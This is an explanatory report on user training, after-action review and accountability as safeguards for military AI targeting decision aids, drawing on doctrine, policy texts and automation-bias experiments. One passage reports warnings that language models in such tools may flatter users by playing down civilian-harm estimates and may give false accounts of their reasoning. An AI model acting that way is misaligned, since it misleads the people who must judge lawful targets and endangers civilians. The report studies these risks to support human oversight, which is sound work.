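# User training and after-action review as safeguards for military AI decision-support tools

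## What the tools do and what the three safeguards are for

A military AI decision-support system, or decision aid, is software that analyses data and makes a recommendation that a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use decision aids to sort intelligence, pick out possible targets, match weapons to them and compare courses of action. They rely on the person who approves the result to catch the software's mistakes. Three safeguards are meant to help that person: training in where the tool fails, after-action reviews (structured discussions of what was meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to change), and rules on who is accountable when someone follows a bad recommendation.

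Commanders have used computer decision aids for decades. Older ones follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Newer ones learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these newer tools by function into description, prediction and prescription, though one product can do all three. A map of every vehicle in drone footage is description, an estimate of where those vehicles will be tomorrow is prediction, and a ranked list of aircraft that could strike them is prescription.

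How well a person can check a tool's output depends on what the tool does. An analyst can compare a vehicle label with a second image, but has no such check for a forecast of what an enemy will do. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares part of the uncertainty in such a forecast to the toss of a fair coin, which cannot be predicted from any number of past tosses. The paper calls for extra scrutiny of any prediction that does not rest on well-understood physical laws.

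### The path of one recommendation

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data-analysis company Palantir, to merge sensor data and plan strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes what its users see. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out the roles of the people involved in targeting. Together, the two documents show the path a recommendation takes, which a hypothetical truck can illustrate.

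A commander first sets objectives, and staff work out which kinds of object are worth attacking to achieve them. A drone then films a truck beside a warehouse, and the video joins the other feeds in Maven. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A computer-vision model, software that recognises objects in images, labels the truck a missile launcher and puts a yellow box round it on an analyst's screen. The analyst validates or rejects the label. If the label stands, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit the truck, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Judge advocates, the military's lawyers, advise on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when troops may use force. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves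 or refuses the strike. After a strike, staff use sensor data to assess its effect and use that assessment in the next round of planning.

The time available for targeting varies a great deal. The U.S. Air Force separates deliberate targeting, where staff have time to put a target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where the target turns up too late to be planned for. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists separate phases in the full cycle for developing targets, analysing capabilities, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. For dynamic targets, the American joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Kill chain" is the military's name for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

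The people who approve targets come late in the sequence. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, examines how a civilian can end up as a target and finds that errors can enter before any operator looks at a name or an image. Someone must first decide which class of people or objects counts as a lawful target, how to sort individuals into it, and which features to use. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes the Israeli military's stated procedure, which confines AI to the intelligence-gathering phase and puts corroboration and legal review after it. This is one belligerent's account of its own practice, and even if it is accurate, the later reviewers start from what the software selected.

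Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish these weapons from decision-support tools by how errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support tool leads to harm only when a person accepts the output and acts on it. Protection therefore has to centre on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the tool's output. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), states that outputs may inform but must not replace human judgement in decisions that the law assigns to people, such as whether a person is a lawful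 target.

The line between supporting a decision and making it can blur in practice. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a selected target, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, point out that Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 approved fire on a wrongly identified track even with a person confirming each engagement. The system was nominally supporting the crews' decision, but they contributed almost nothing to it.

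### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst reads "launcher" on the yellow box and passes it on without looking at the truck. Kahn and colleagues describe two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the officer approves the strike but the truck was a water tanker. In an error of omission, a person fails to act or check because the system gave no alert, as when nobody looks inside the warehouse because the software marks no one there.

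Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, means rejecting automated advice that is more reliable than the alternative. An analyst might see the software mislabel one tanker, turn the labels off for a week, and miss more launchers by eye than the software would have. Calibrated trust means relying on the system as much as its accuracy in the current conditions warrants. An analyst with calibrated trust accepts labels quickly over open desert, where the model was accurate in tests, and checks every label over a snow-covered town, where nobody has tested it.

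Behaviour alone does not show which of these is at work, because an analyst who rejects half the recommendations of a poor tool is being sensible. Telling aversion from good judgement requires knowing how often the tool is right. Test and evaluation provides that knowledge by measuring a system's performance before and during use, but the results go out of date. Probasco and colleagues note that a model that learnt to find flooded buildings in images of Houston would not necessarily work on images of Germany or Russia, and that operators cannot always see such a decline in performance. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also invent plausible reasons for a recommendation, and these can make people more likely to accept a wrong one.

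Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user, the design of the system, and the organisation's rules and habits. User training addresses only some of these causes.

### A worked example of the approval step

As an illustration not based on any fielded system, suppose a decision aid produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. This stops 30 wrong recommendations and lets 20 through, while losing 95 good ones. Of the 875 approved recommendations, 2.3% are wrong, compared with 5% if there were no reviewer. That is an improvement, but 20 wrong strikes is a poor result for a check that many people consider decisive.

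| Reviewer | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Total approved | Wrong ones approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Starting case | 60% | 10% (95) | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Sharper | 80% | 10% (95) | 865 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Warier, no sharper | 80% | 24% (228) | 732 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Hurried | 30% | 10% (95) | 890 | 35 | 3.9% |
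| Guessing | 10% | 10% (95) | 900 | 45 | 5.0% |

Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% halves the number of missed errors, from 20 to 10. There are two ways to do this, with very different drawbacks. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people pick a signal out of noise. The theory distinguishes between sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones) and response bias (the general readiness to say "wrong").

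In the theory's simplest form, sensitivity is the catch rate minus the false-rejection rate, after converting both to standard deviations on a bell curve. For the reviewer in the starting case, that is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. If the same reviewer reaches an 80% catch rate (0.84) only by becoming more suspicious, sensitivity stays at 1.53 and the false-rejection rate rises to about 24% (0.84 − 1.53 = −0.69). The unit then loses 228 good recommendations instead of 95. If a course reports only its graduates' catch rate, readers can't tell whether it produced the third row of the table or the fourth.

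Time pressure can lower the catch rate. The Army Times article *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a study of Maven that gives the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. That allows one person 3.6 seconds per decision. If the work is split evenly among 20 people, the approximate size of the cell that used Maven in a series of US Army exercises, each person has 72 seconds per decision, provided they do nothing else. If haste cuts the catch rate to 30%, 35 wrong recommendations pass. If it also makes the reviewer reject only 2% of the right ones, approvals rise to 966, which looks like an improvement to anyone who counts only output. In the bottom row of the table, the reviewer rejects right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so the approved list has the same proportion of errors as the original list. The size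 of the drop in the catch rate is assumed here. Kahn and colleagues list time constraints, workload and stress among the things that can make automation bias worse, but don't quantify their effects.

A real recommendation passes an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, but their checks are seldom independent. If they were, and each person caught 60% of the errors, only about 3 of the 50 would get through, although the three together would also reject about 257 good recommendations. If all three work from the same labelled image, a convincing mistake will convince them all, and in the worst case the second and third checks add nothing. More approvers also can't correct an omission by studying the list more closely, because the people in the warehouse whom the software failed to mark are not on it.

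This is why many writers distrust the phrase "human in the loop". Nadibaidze and colleagues warn of people becoming "rubber stamps", and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), writing about automated decisions in general, says that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. CSIS is more confident about Maven, which it says can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It gives figures for speed and staffing, including more than 1,000 targets struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, but none for how often the approved targets were right.

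### The intended cycle, and what would show that it works

The safeguards are meant to work as a loop. Before use, for example, training teaches the analyst that the model confuses water tankers with launchers when the sun is low. After use, reviewers find that the unit approved two such tankers in a week, and ask what the analyst saw and how much time he or she had. The developers then retrain the model or add a warning to the display, and the instructors change the course to match. Accountability gives the unit a reason to do this work, which takes time that a busy unit would rather spend otherwise. Probasco and colleagues recommend most of the steps in this loop: qualification of operators, repeated certification of whole units, routine logging of how the system performs, and incident reports that reach developers and other users. A policy summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research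 centre where several of them work, recommends that units document users' mistakes along with the software's flaws. These are proposals, and the case for them rests mainly on analogy with other military safety programmes.

Evaluators could test whether training works by planting known errors among good recommendations and comparing how trained and untrained users respond. The test has to record both the errors users catch and the good recommendations they wrongly reject, for the reason the table shows. It also has to run at operational speed, some weeks after the course, with kinds of error that users did not practise on in the course. Attendance records and satisfaction surveys show only that the training took place.

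Reviews can be tested by comparing the later performance of units that hold them with that of similar units that do not. Real strikes are harder to review than exercises because reviewers have to establish what was actually there. The assessment after a strike may depend on the same sensors that produced the mistake. A rejected recommendation leads to no strike, so there is nothing to assess. The 95 good recommendations in the example therefore leave almost no evidence, and a unit could drift into algorithm aversion for a long time without finding out.

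A change to the system is easier to verify, at least in principle. There should be a finding, a dated change to the model, the display or the procedure, and a repeat test on the case that went wrong. The repeat test is the important part because a new software version may still have the fault. The test should also cover cases that used to go right, since retraining a model to recognise tankers can make it worse at recognising launchers.

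Accountability is the hardest safeguard to test. Punishing someone after a bad strike shows that the rules are enforced, but it is weak evidence that anyone trains or reviews more carefully as a result. It would be better to compare similar units under different rules, for instance to see whether units in which a named officer answers for the reviews hold more of them and get more faults fixed. Counts of reported errors are not enough on their own, because a rise may mean that the tool has got worse or that people have become more candid, and a fall may mean that people are afraid to report errors.

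## What armed forces require users to learn

Governments have addressed training in several documents on military AI, and two international texts explicitly mention automation bias. One clearly covers decision aids but is not binding. The other covers only autonomous weapons, as does much of the best-known American rule. Both international texts let each government decide what operators must be able to do when using a system, and how well.

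### The written rules

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has the widest reach. The United States drafted the non-binding text, and states unveiled it in The Hague in February 2023. By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a commentary from West Point's law-of-war institute. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, an article for the Pentagon's news service, put the number at 47 later that month.

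Under provision G of the Declaration, states should train the people who use military AI, or who approve its use, to understand what a system can and cannot do, so that they can make judgements that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The Declaration's description of AI includes generating recommendations and performing tasks that stay "purely in the digital realm", so it covers a tool such as Maven even though Maven does not fire weapons.

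The provision requires trainees to "sufficiently" understand the system but sets no test, pass mark or date for a refresher, so a government could claim to have met it with a half-day briefing or a month's course. It also names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a government could report a course as a success even if it only made people warier of the system. It is also unclear who must be trained. "Use or approve the use of" covers the analyst who operates the software and the commander who authorises it, but applies less clearly to the lawyer who receives a target folder hours later and may not know that software picked the target. Endorsing states undertake to release "appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures, which gives outsiders a basis for requesting course outlines and results, although each state judges for itself what is appropriate.

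The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular types of weapon. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, states should give operators and those in the chain of command "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" so that they understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations. The same paragraph calls for testing with realistic simulations. Pairing testing with training is sensible because instructors can teach only the limitations that testers have found. States should also prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", though the draft doesn't specify a method.

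The draft applies only to autonomous weapons, so its line on automation bias does not cover decision aids that make recommendations to a person. Yet operators of these aids routinely accept or reject what the software proposes, while operators of autonomous weapons have the least to do in each engagement.

Delegates argued over this wording at the group's last session. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain proposed that training should reach the whole chain of command and control, "in particular" those who operate the weapons. Ukraine wanted to change the draft to say that states "must" deal with bias, instead of "should". Australia and Mexico wanted simulations to be realistic, while Britain suggested requiring simulations only "when necessary".

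The chair then softened the paragraph on understanding. In another United Nations transcript, he explains that an understanding "is difficult to ensure", and that states would instead ensure that the system can be understood. This matters for training because a weapon with a clear manual can be understood even if none of the operators on duty has read it. The chair used the same wording when he presented the report that the group had adopted by consensus on 4 September, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. In November the treaty's members gave the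 expert group two years to develop an instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

American policy has a similar boundary. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, object that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute the omission to a presumption that such tools preserve human judgement because they only shape the use of force without carrying it out. But in their view, the software has already narrowed the options before a person sees them.

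Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, reads American policy more broadly, taking the phrase about appropriate human judgement to cover all military AI. Both readings can be right, because the phrase can express a general approach even if the directive that contains it binds only weapons programmes. An inspector who wanted to see the training records for a target-recommendation tool could appeal to that approach but, on Rosen and Anderson-Samways's reading, could not cite the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision aids and to update its training requirements so that operators, commanders and technical staff all learn how these tools fail.

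The Pentagon is pressing for faster adoption of AI. According to Military Times, its 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows and operational concepts around current AI capabilities. This makes it harder to keep training current, because new models make new errors and the warning signs taught in last year's course may no longer apply. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for more AI education across the forces and specialised training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. His request suggests that he considered existing training inadequate, but it is weak evidence of what courses exist.

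Britain and NATO have general principles for military AI that cover decision-support tools. NATO adopted six in 2021, including reliability, bias mitigation, and explainability and traceability, and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Under Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. The Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on putting the principles into practice, in November 2024. On paper, the British standard is stricter than the UN group's because a unit with an untrained operator would breach it, but "appropriately" is as open to interpretation as "sufficiently" in provision G.

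A training requirement does not show that users are competent. The endorsements of the Declaration show that dozens of governments think users need training, but not whether a given analyst can spot a mislabelled tanker. Even a legal duty does not guarantee that there are staff to provide the training. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which it set up as a hub for analysis and training on civilian harm. But an inspector general's review released in May 2026 found that the wider civilian-harm programme had lost staff or had them reassigned, according to Military Times.

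### What a user has to be able to do

CSET groups the limits of decision aids under scope, data and the way people interact with them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list the ways the newest tools could fail. Seven skills follow from these two accounts.

An operator should be able to state the conditions in which the developers tested the tool, because otherwise the operator can't tell when the unit has left them. These conditions include the enemy's behaviour as well as the terrain, light and type of sensor, such as drone video of a desert in daylight. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a decision aid that developers have rewarded for staying consistent with existing doctrine, and that does badly against an opponent who fights irregularly. The tested conditions are harder to state for a tool without a clear scope, such as an assistant that accepts any typed question, including those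 that nobody has evaluated. CSET recommends that commanders fix the time, place and context in which a unit may use a tool.

Users also need to find the age and origin of the data behind a recommendation. A marker on a map looks the same whether the image beneath it is an hour or eight years old, and in eight years a barracks can become a clinic. Origin matters because military data are uneven and can be falsified. Sensors cover some places better than others, social media posts reflect only the people who post, enemies plant decoys, and someone may have deliberately fed the system false sensor readings. Training can teach users to check age and origin only if the system records them. At the UN talks, the British delegation explained traceability as the ability to reconstruct, among other things, the "data lineage" behind an output. Traceability is one of the properties that the final UN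 text no longer mentions.

Confidence scores take more explaining, because a score can be sound in testing and badly wrong in the field if the mix of objects changes. A score of 95% is sound if about 95 of every 100 outputs with that score are right. In an invented example, a model flags 90% of missile launchers and 5% of ordinary trucks. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its flags are right (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05)). In a district with 20 launchers and 980 trucks, the same model flags 18 launchers and 49 trucks, so only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are right, though the display may still show 95%.

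Scores also mislead when one recommendation rests on several steps. A strike might make sense only if the vehicle is a launcher, belongs to the enemy and will still be there in an hour. If each of these has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that people check less when many analytical steps are combined into one recommendation. A high score for "launcher" also doesn't show who is standing next to the vehicle or whether a strike would be lawful.

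Recognising when a language model's fluent answer is false is a separate skill. People who are unsure often sound hesitant, but a language model's wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the Maven Smart System reportedly includes Anthropic's language model Claude. They warn that such models may also give users answers they want to hear, for instance by playing down an estimate of civilian harm that would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed this tendency in experiments. Rosen and Anderson-Samways infer that it could carry over to military tools, but they do not document a case.

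The user should open the report that the model cites and check that it contains the claim. It also helps to ask the model what is in a building rather than ask it to confirm that the building is empty. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the Pentagon should buy systems that produce a readable and faithful record of their reasoning. A faithful record would help an investigator, but language models can produce false accounts of their reasoning, so a user should not count the model's own explanation as a second source.

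Independent verification means checking the tool's output against evidence that could contradict it, such as a report from an observer on the ground. Another frame from the same drone video seldom will. Verification matters most when the output fits what the analyst already believed, because confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what one expects, then adds to automation bias. People who defer to a tool for months may lose the ability to do the assessment themselves, so a unit needs regular practice with the software switched off.

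Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, but operators may not have time. At the September hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI had compressed some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. If nobody can follow a review rule at that speed, operators will learn to skip it. A unit that cannot check everything should train its operators to prioritize certain checks, such as those on targets near civilians and on outputs produced in conditions where the tool was not tested.

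To stop or escalate, users must know how to reject a single recommendation, how to switch off a function and whom to call. They also need the authority to do so, which a course can explain but not grant. Mysyshyn told the hearing that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system, and that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control.

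Stopping the machine is not always right. Kahn describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a carrier catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must stay "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. A catapult launch is short and follows well-understood physics, and engineers can test it repeatedly. Identifying a vehicle in a town under attack has none of these advantages, so the case for a hands-off rule is much weaker there. Users have to learn in training which of their tasks resemble the catapult launch.

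The last skill is reporting errors in a form that others can use. A single user sees too few mistakes to notice a pattern, and developers cannot correct faults they never hear about. Chapa told the hearing that small changes in input can produce substantially different outputs from statistical AI, and that it can be hard to work out afterwards how a complex system reached a recommendation. A report that says only "it got the truck wrong" is therefore of little use. The user needs to record the image, the output, the time and the software version before any of them changes. CSET proposes making a designated officer in each unit responsible for collecting these records.

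CSET also recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations. An examiner could test each of the seven skills with a task of this kind:

| Skill | A possible examination task |
|---|---|
| State the tested conditions | Sort ten missions into those inside and outside the tool's tested range |
| Find the age and origin of data | Pick out the one target whose supporting image is years old |
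| Read a confidence score | Estimate how many of 67 flags are right, given how rare launchers are |
| Recognise a false answer | Find the invented citation in a fluent intelligence summary |
| Verify independently | Choose, from five sources, those that do not rely on the original sensor |
| Stop or escalate | Halt a strike proposal within the time available and call the right officer |
| Report an error | Write a report from which a developer can reproduce the fault |

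Several of these tasks need good recommendations mixed in with the bad.

### General courses and training on one system

General AI literacy covers how a model learns from data, why it fails on unfamiliar cases and what automation bias is. Training on a specific system covers when that system makes errors, where its display shows the date of an image and how to switch a function off. Aviation makes the same distinction by requiring the pilot of a large airliner to hold both a licence, which shows general ability, and a type rating for that model of aircraft.

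A general course can teach an analyst what precision and recall mean and how to calculate them. Precision is the share of a model's flags that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it flags. In the invented district above, precision was 27% and recall was 90%. To learn such figures for a particular tool, an analyst needs a course on that tool that includes recent test results from the region where the unit is working.

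The Pentagon's 2020 AI Education Strategy is a plan for general education. The department's training combines open online courses, live small-group sessions, virtual classrooms and a final project on the job. The strategy sorts the workforce into six groups: those who lead, drive, create, facilitate, embed or employ AI. Most users of a decision aid would belong to the last. Sorting people this way makes sense, because a general deciding whether to adopt a tool and a sergeant checking its labels need to know different things. But someone who validates targets needs to know far more than someone who drafts letters with a chatbot, and both fall under "employ AI".

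Japan has also put AI literacy ahead of training on particular tools. The Ministry of Defense's first basic policy on AI, issued in July 2024, warns of errors and biases and limits AI to assisting human judgement. The Air Self-Defense Force has stressed "literacy education" for personnel. Starting with literacy makes sense for a force that is still choosing its systems. An experiment at West Point tested whether general instruction alone helps people catch a machine's mistakes.

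The F/A-18 manual is a good example of instruction on one system. It specifies what the pilot's hands should do during a given manoeuvre, and an instructor can see at once whether the pilot has done it. Instruction on a decision aid could include equally concrete rules, such as "do not accept a vehicle label from an image taken at dusk without a second sensor".

Kahn argues that armed forces may be better placed than companies to manage the risks of AI, because they control their users through testing, doctrine and rigorous training and have decades of experience with automated systems. A commander can bar an unqualified operator from the console, which a company that sells a chatbot to the public can hardly do. But the experience with automated systems may transfer less well, because a decision aid's errors can change whenever its model is updated or it is moved to a new region. A flight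 computer with fixed software does the same thing every time in the same conditions, so a pilot's training stays valid for years. A qualification to use a decision aid would have to name the software version and region it covers, and lapse when either changes enough to alter the errors.

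## Experiments on training people to catch a machine's errors

A qualification to use a decision aid has value only if the training behind it changes what people do when the tool is wrong. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, first with flight simulators and later with military tasks. In an experiment, the researcher decides when the machine will err and so knows which errors a person caught. Experiments are less realistic than actual use, since the subjects are often students and no lives depend on their decisions.

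### Warnings and instructions in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short trials on a desktop simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response, and the other half had only the map and the gauges. The experimenters told the first group that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges never were. Across 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong directive on another six.

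Students with the monitor made more errors of omission. They missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events the monitor did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the monitor also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong directives even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of them resisted all six directives, and 23% followed all six.

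The monitor still helped overall. Its users gave 88.7 correct responses over all 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it. On the 88 events the monitor handled correctly, the scores were 83.0 and 71.9. It therefore gained its users about 11 correct responses on those events and lost them about six on the other 12. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the monitor would have stopped helping once it got roughly one event in five wrong. This calculation treats all events as equal, which a targeting cell can't do, because responding faster to two correct buildings doesn't make up for hitting the wrong one.

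The advance warning had not been enough. The students underestimated the monitor's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its directives were right when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed the wrong ones. Students who said that the monitor let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.66 for errors of commission and 0.44 for errors of omission, among only 39 people. A course that lowers trainees' stated trust in a tool may therefore do little to change their behaviour.

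Professional pilots also act on a machine's warning alone when they know it is not enough. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not sufficient to diagnose a fire, so a written examination would not have revealed the problem.

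Skitka's second experiment varied the training. The 144 students used the same simulator, some alone and some in pairs, and received one of three kinds of instruction. One group was told, as usual, that they could check the monitor's directives against the gauges. A second group was told that they must. A third was taught what errors of omission and commission are and how to avoid them, and was also required to check. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

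Participants given the usual instructions followed, on average, 3.84 of six wrong directives. Those ordered to check followed 3.31, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Those taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59, about a third fewer than with the usual instructions. The word "Verify" and the presence of a second crew member had no measurable effect. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise concluded in the journal version that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

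This is direct but limited evidence that training can work, and the training took few resources. Even the best group followed 43% of the wrong directives. The test came straight after the lesson and used the same two errors the lesson had described, so it can't show whether the effect would last a month or extend beyond those errors. Skitka doesn't report how many good directives each group refused, so the best group may have become more suspicious of all directives without getting better at spotting the wrong ones.

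Training probably failed to reduce omissions because nothing prompts a person to look for a missing directive. Someone who remembers the lesson can check a wrong directive when it appears on the screen, but catching a missing one requires scanning everything continually, which is the work the machine was supposed to take over. Alberdi, reviewing research on computer-aided alerts in medicine and elsewhere, warns that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it makes training and new procedures look like the natural remedies, although they do not address all the causes. A short course might teach an analyst to check each yellow box on the drone footage, yet the analyst might still never search the parts of the image that have no box. A separate search with the labels switched off might help analysts catch more of what the software missed than another hour of instruction would.

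### Practice with failures

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether people check a decision aid more thoroughly if they have seen it fail during training. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. One group encountered wrong diagnoses in training, while the other was only told that the aid could make them. The group that had encountered them later looked at more of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, though still not all of it. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

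The result favours practice over a briefing, but both the practice and the test used wrong diagnoses. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell tested different kinds of failure in *Experience of Automation Failures in Training* (2016). They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. The automation worked perfectly for one group, misdiagnosed faults for another, and failed to detect some faults for the third. A week later, all the participants took a three-hour test that included both misdiagnoses and missed faults.

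People who had practised with missed faults still showed very high automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed a fault. The practice may even have encouraged this bias, because an aid that sometimes misses a fault but is always right when it reports one gives users good reason to trust its reports. The differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test, as people saw the automation at work and adjusted their trust to what they saw.

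The experiment was small, with forty-five people in three groups, and it involved process control rather than targeting. Still, it suggests that if a target-recognition course uses only cases in which the software overlooked a launcher, trainees may learn to search harder but also to assume that whatever the software marks is a launcher. To protect against both errors, the course also has to include cases in which the software marks something that isn't a launcher.

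Everyday use is a poor substitute for planned practice. In their 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that drivers who learn to use a driver-assistance system only by driving can misunderstand it after a few encounters. In at least one study, drivers who started with a more capable system carried a baseline of trust over to other, potentially less capable ones. An analyst who moves from a good tool to a weaker one could make the same mistake.

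### Why an accurate tool is harder to supervise

Errors in a good tool are harder to catch because they are rare. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low.

The reason is probably that people learn from checking whether it is worth the effort. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 100 recommendations and an analyst receives 20 a day. Checking every one turns up about one error in a working week, and the rest of the effort only confirms that the tool was right. An analyst who stops checking saves a good deal of time and may notice no ill effect for days. When a tool has periods of frequent errors, its users find enough of them to remember why they check.

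A more accurate tool can still be the better choice even if it makes its reviewer less vigilant. In the earlier worked example, 20 of the 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations got past the reviewer. Suppose a better tool makes only 10 errors, but its reviewer has come to trust it and catches just 20% of them. Eight errors get through, so the unit is still better off. But it can end up worse off when conditions change. If the unit moves to a region where the tool again makes 50 errors per 1,000 and the reviewer still catches only 20%, 40 get through, twice as many as before the tool improved.

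Kahn and colleagues infer from the review that automation bias is mainly a matter of human factors and training. That is only partly convincing, because a lecture cannot change what an operator sees at the console every day, while planted errors can. Airport security scanners already insert images of fictitious weapons into scans of real luggage. A targeting unit could similarly plant errors in the tool's output during exercises, so that its analysts see errors more often than the tool makes them. Doing this on a live feed would be reckless, since someone might act on a planted target.

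### Making people answer for accuracy

Accountability might keep people checking where training does not. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than other students. This suggests that accountability can make people more vigilant, at least when they are accountable for the right thing. A unit that judges its analysts by the number of targets they process would be pushing them to check less.

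The same approach did not work with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpits", which show flight data on computer screens. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But when the researchers looked back through the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported a similar link among students and commercial pilots.

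Conscientious people may both feel responsible and check carefully, so the link does not show that a commander could produce careful checking by demanding a sense of responsibility. The pilots may also have had little room to become more careful, since they already answer for passengers' lives every working day and the prospect of a psychologist's questions probably adds little to that. The threat of a court martial is far more serious than anything in these experiments, and it could make people check the machine's advice more or just reject it more often. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, finds surprisingly little research on how accountability works between people and automation.

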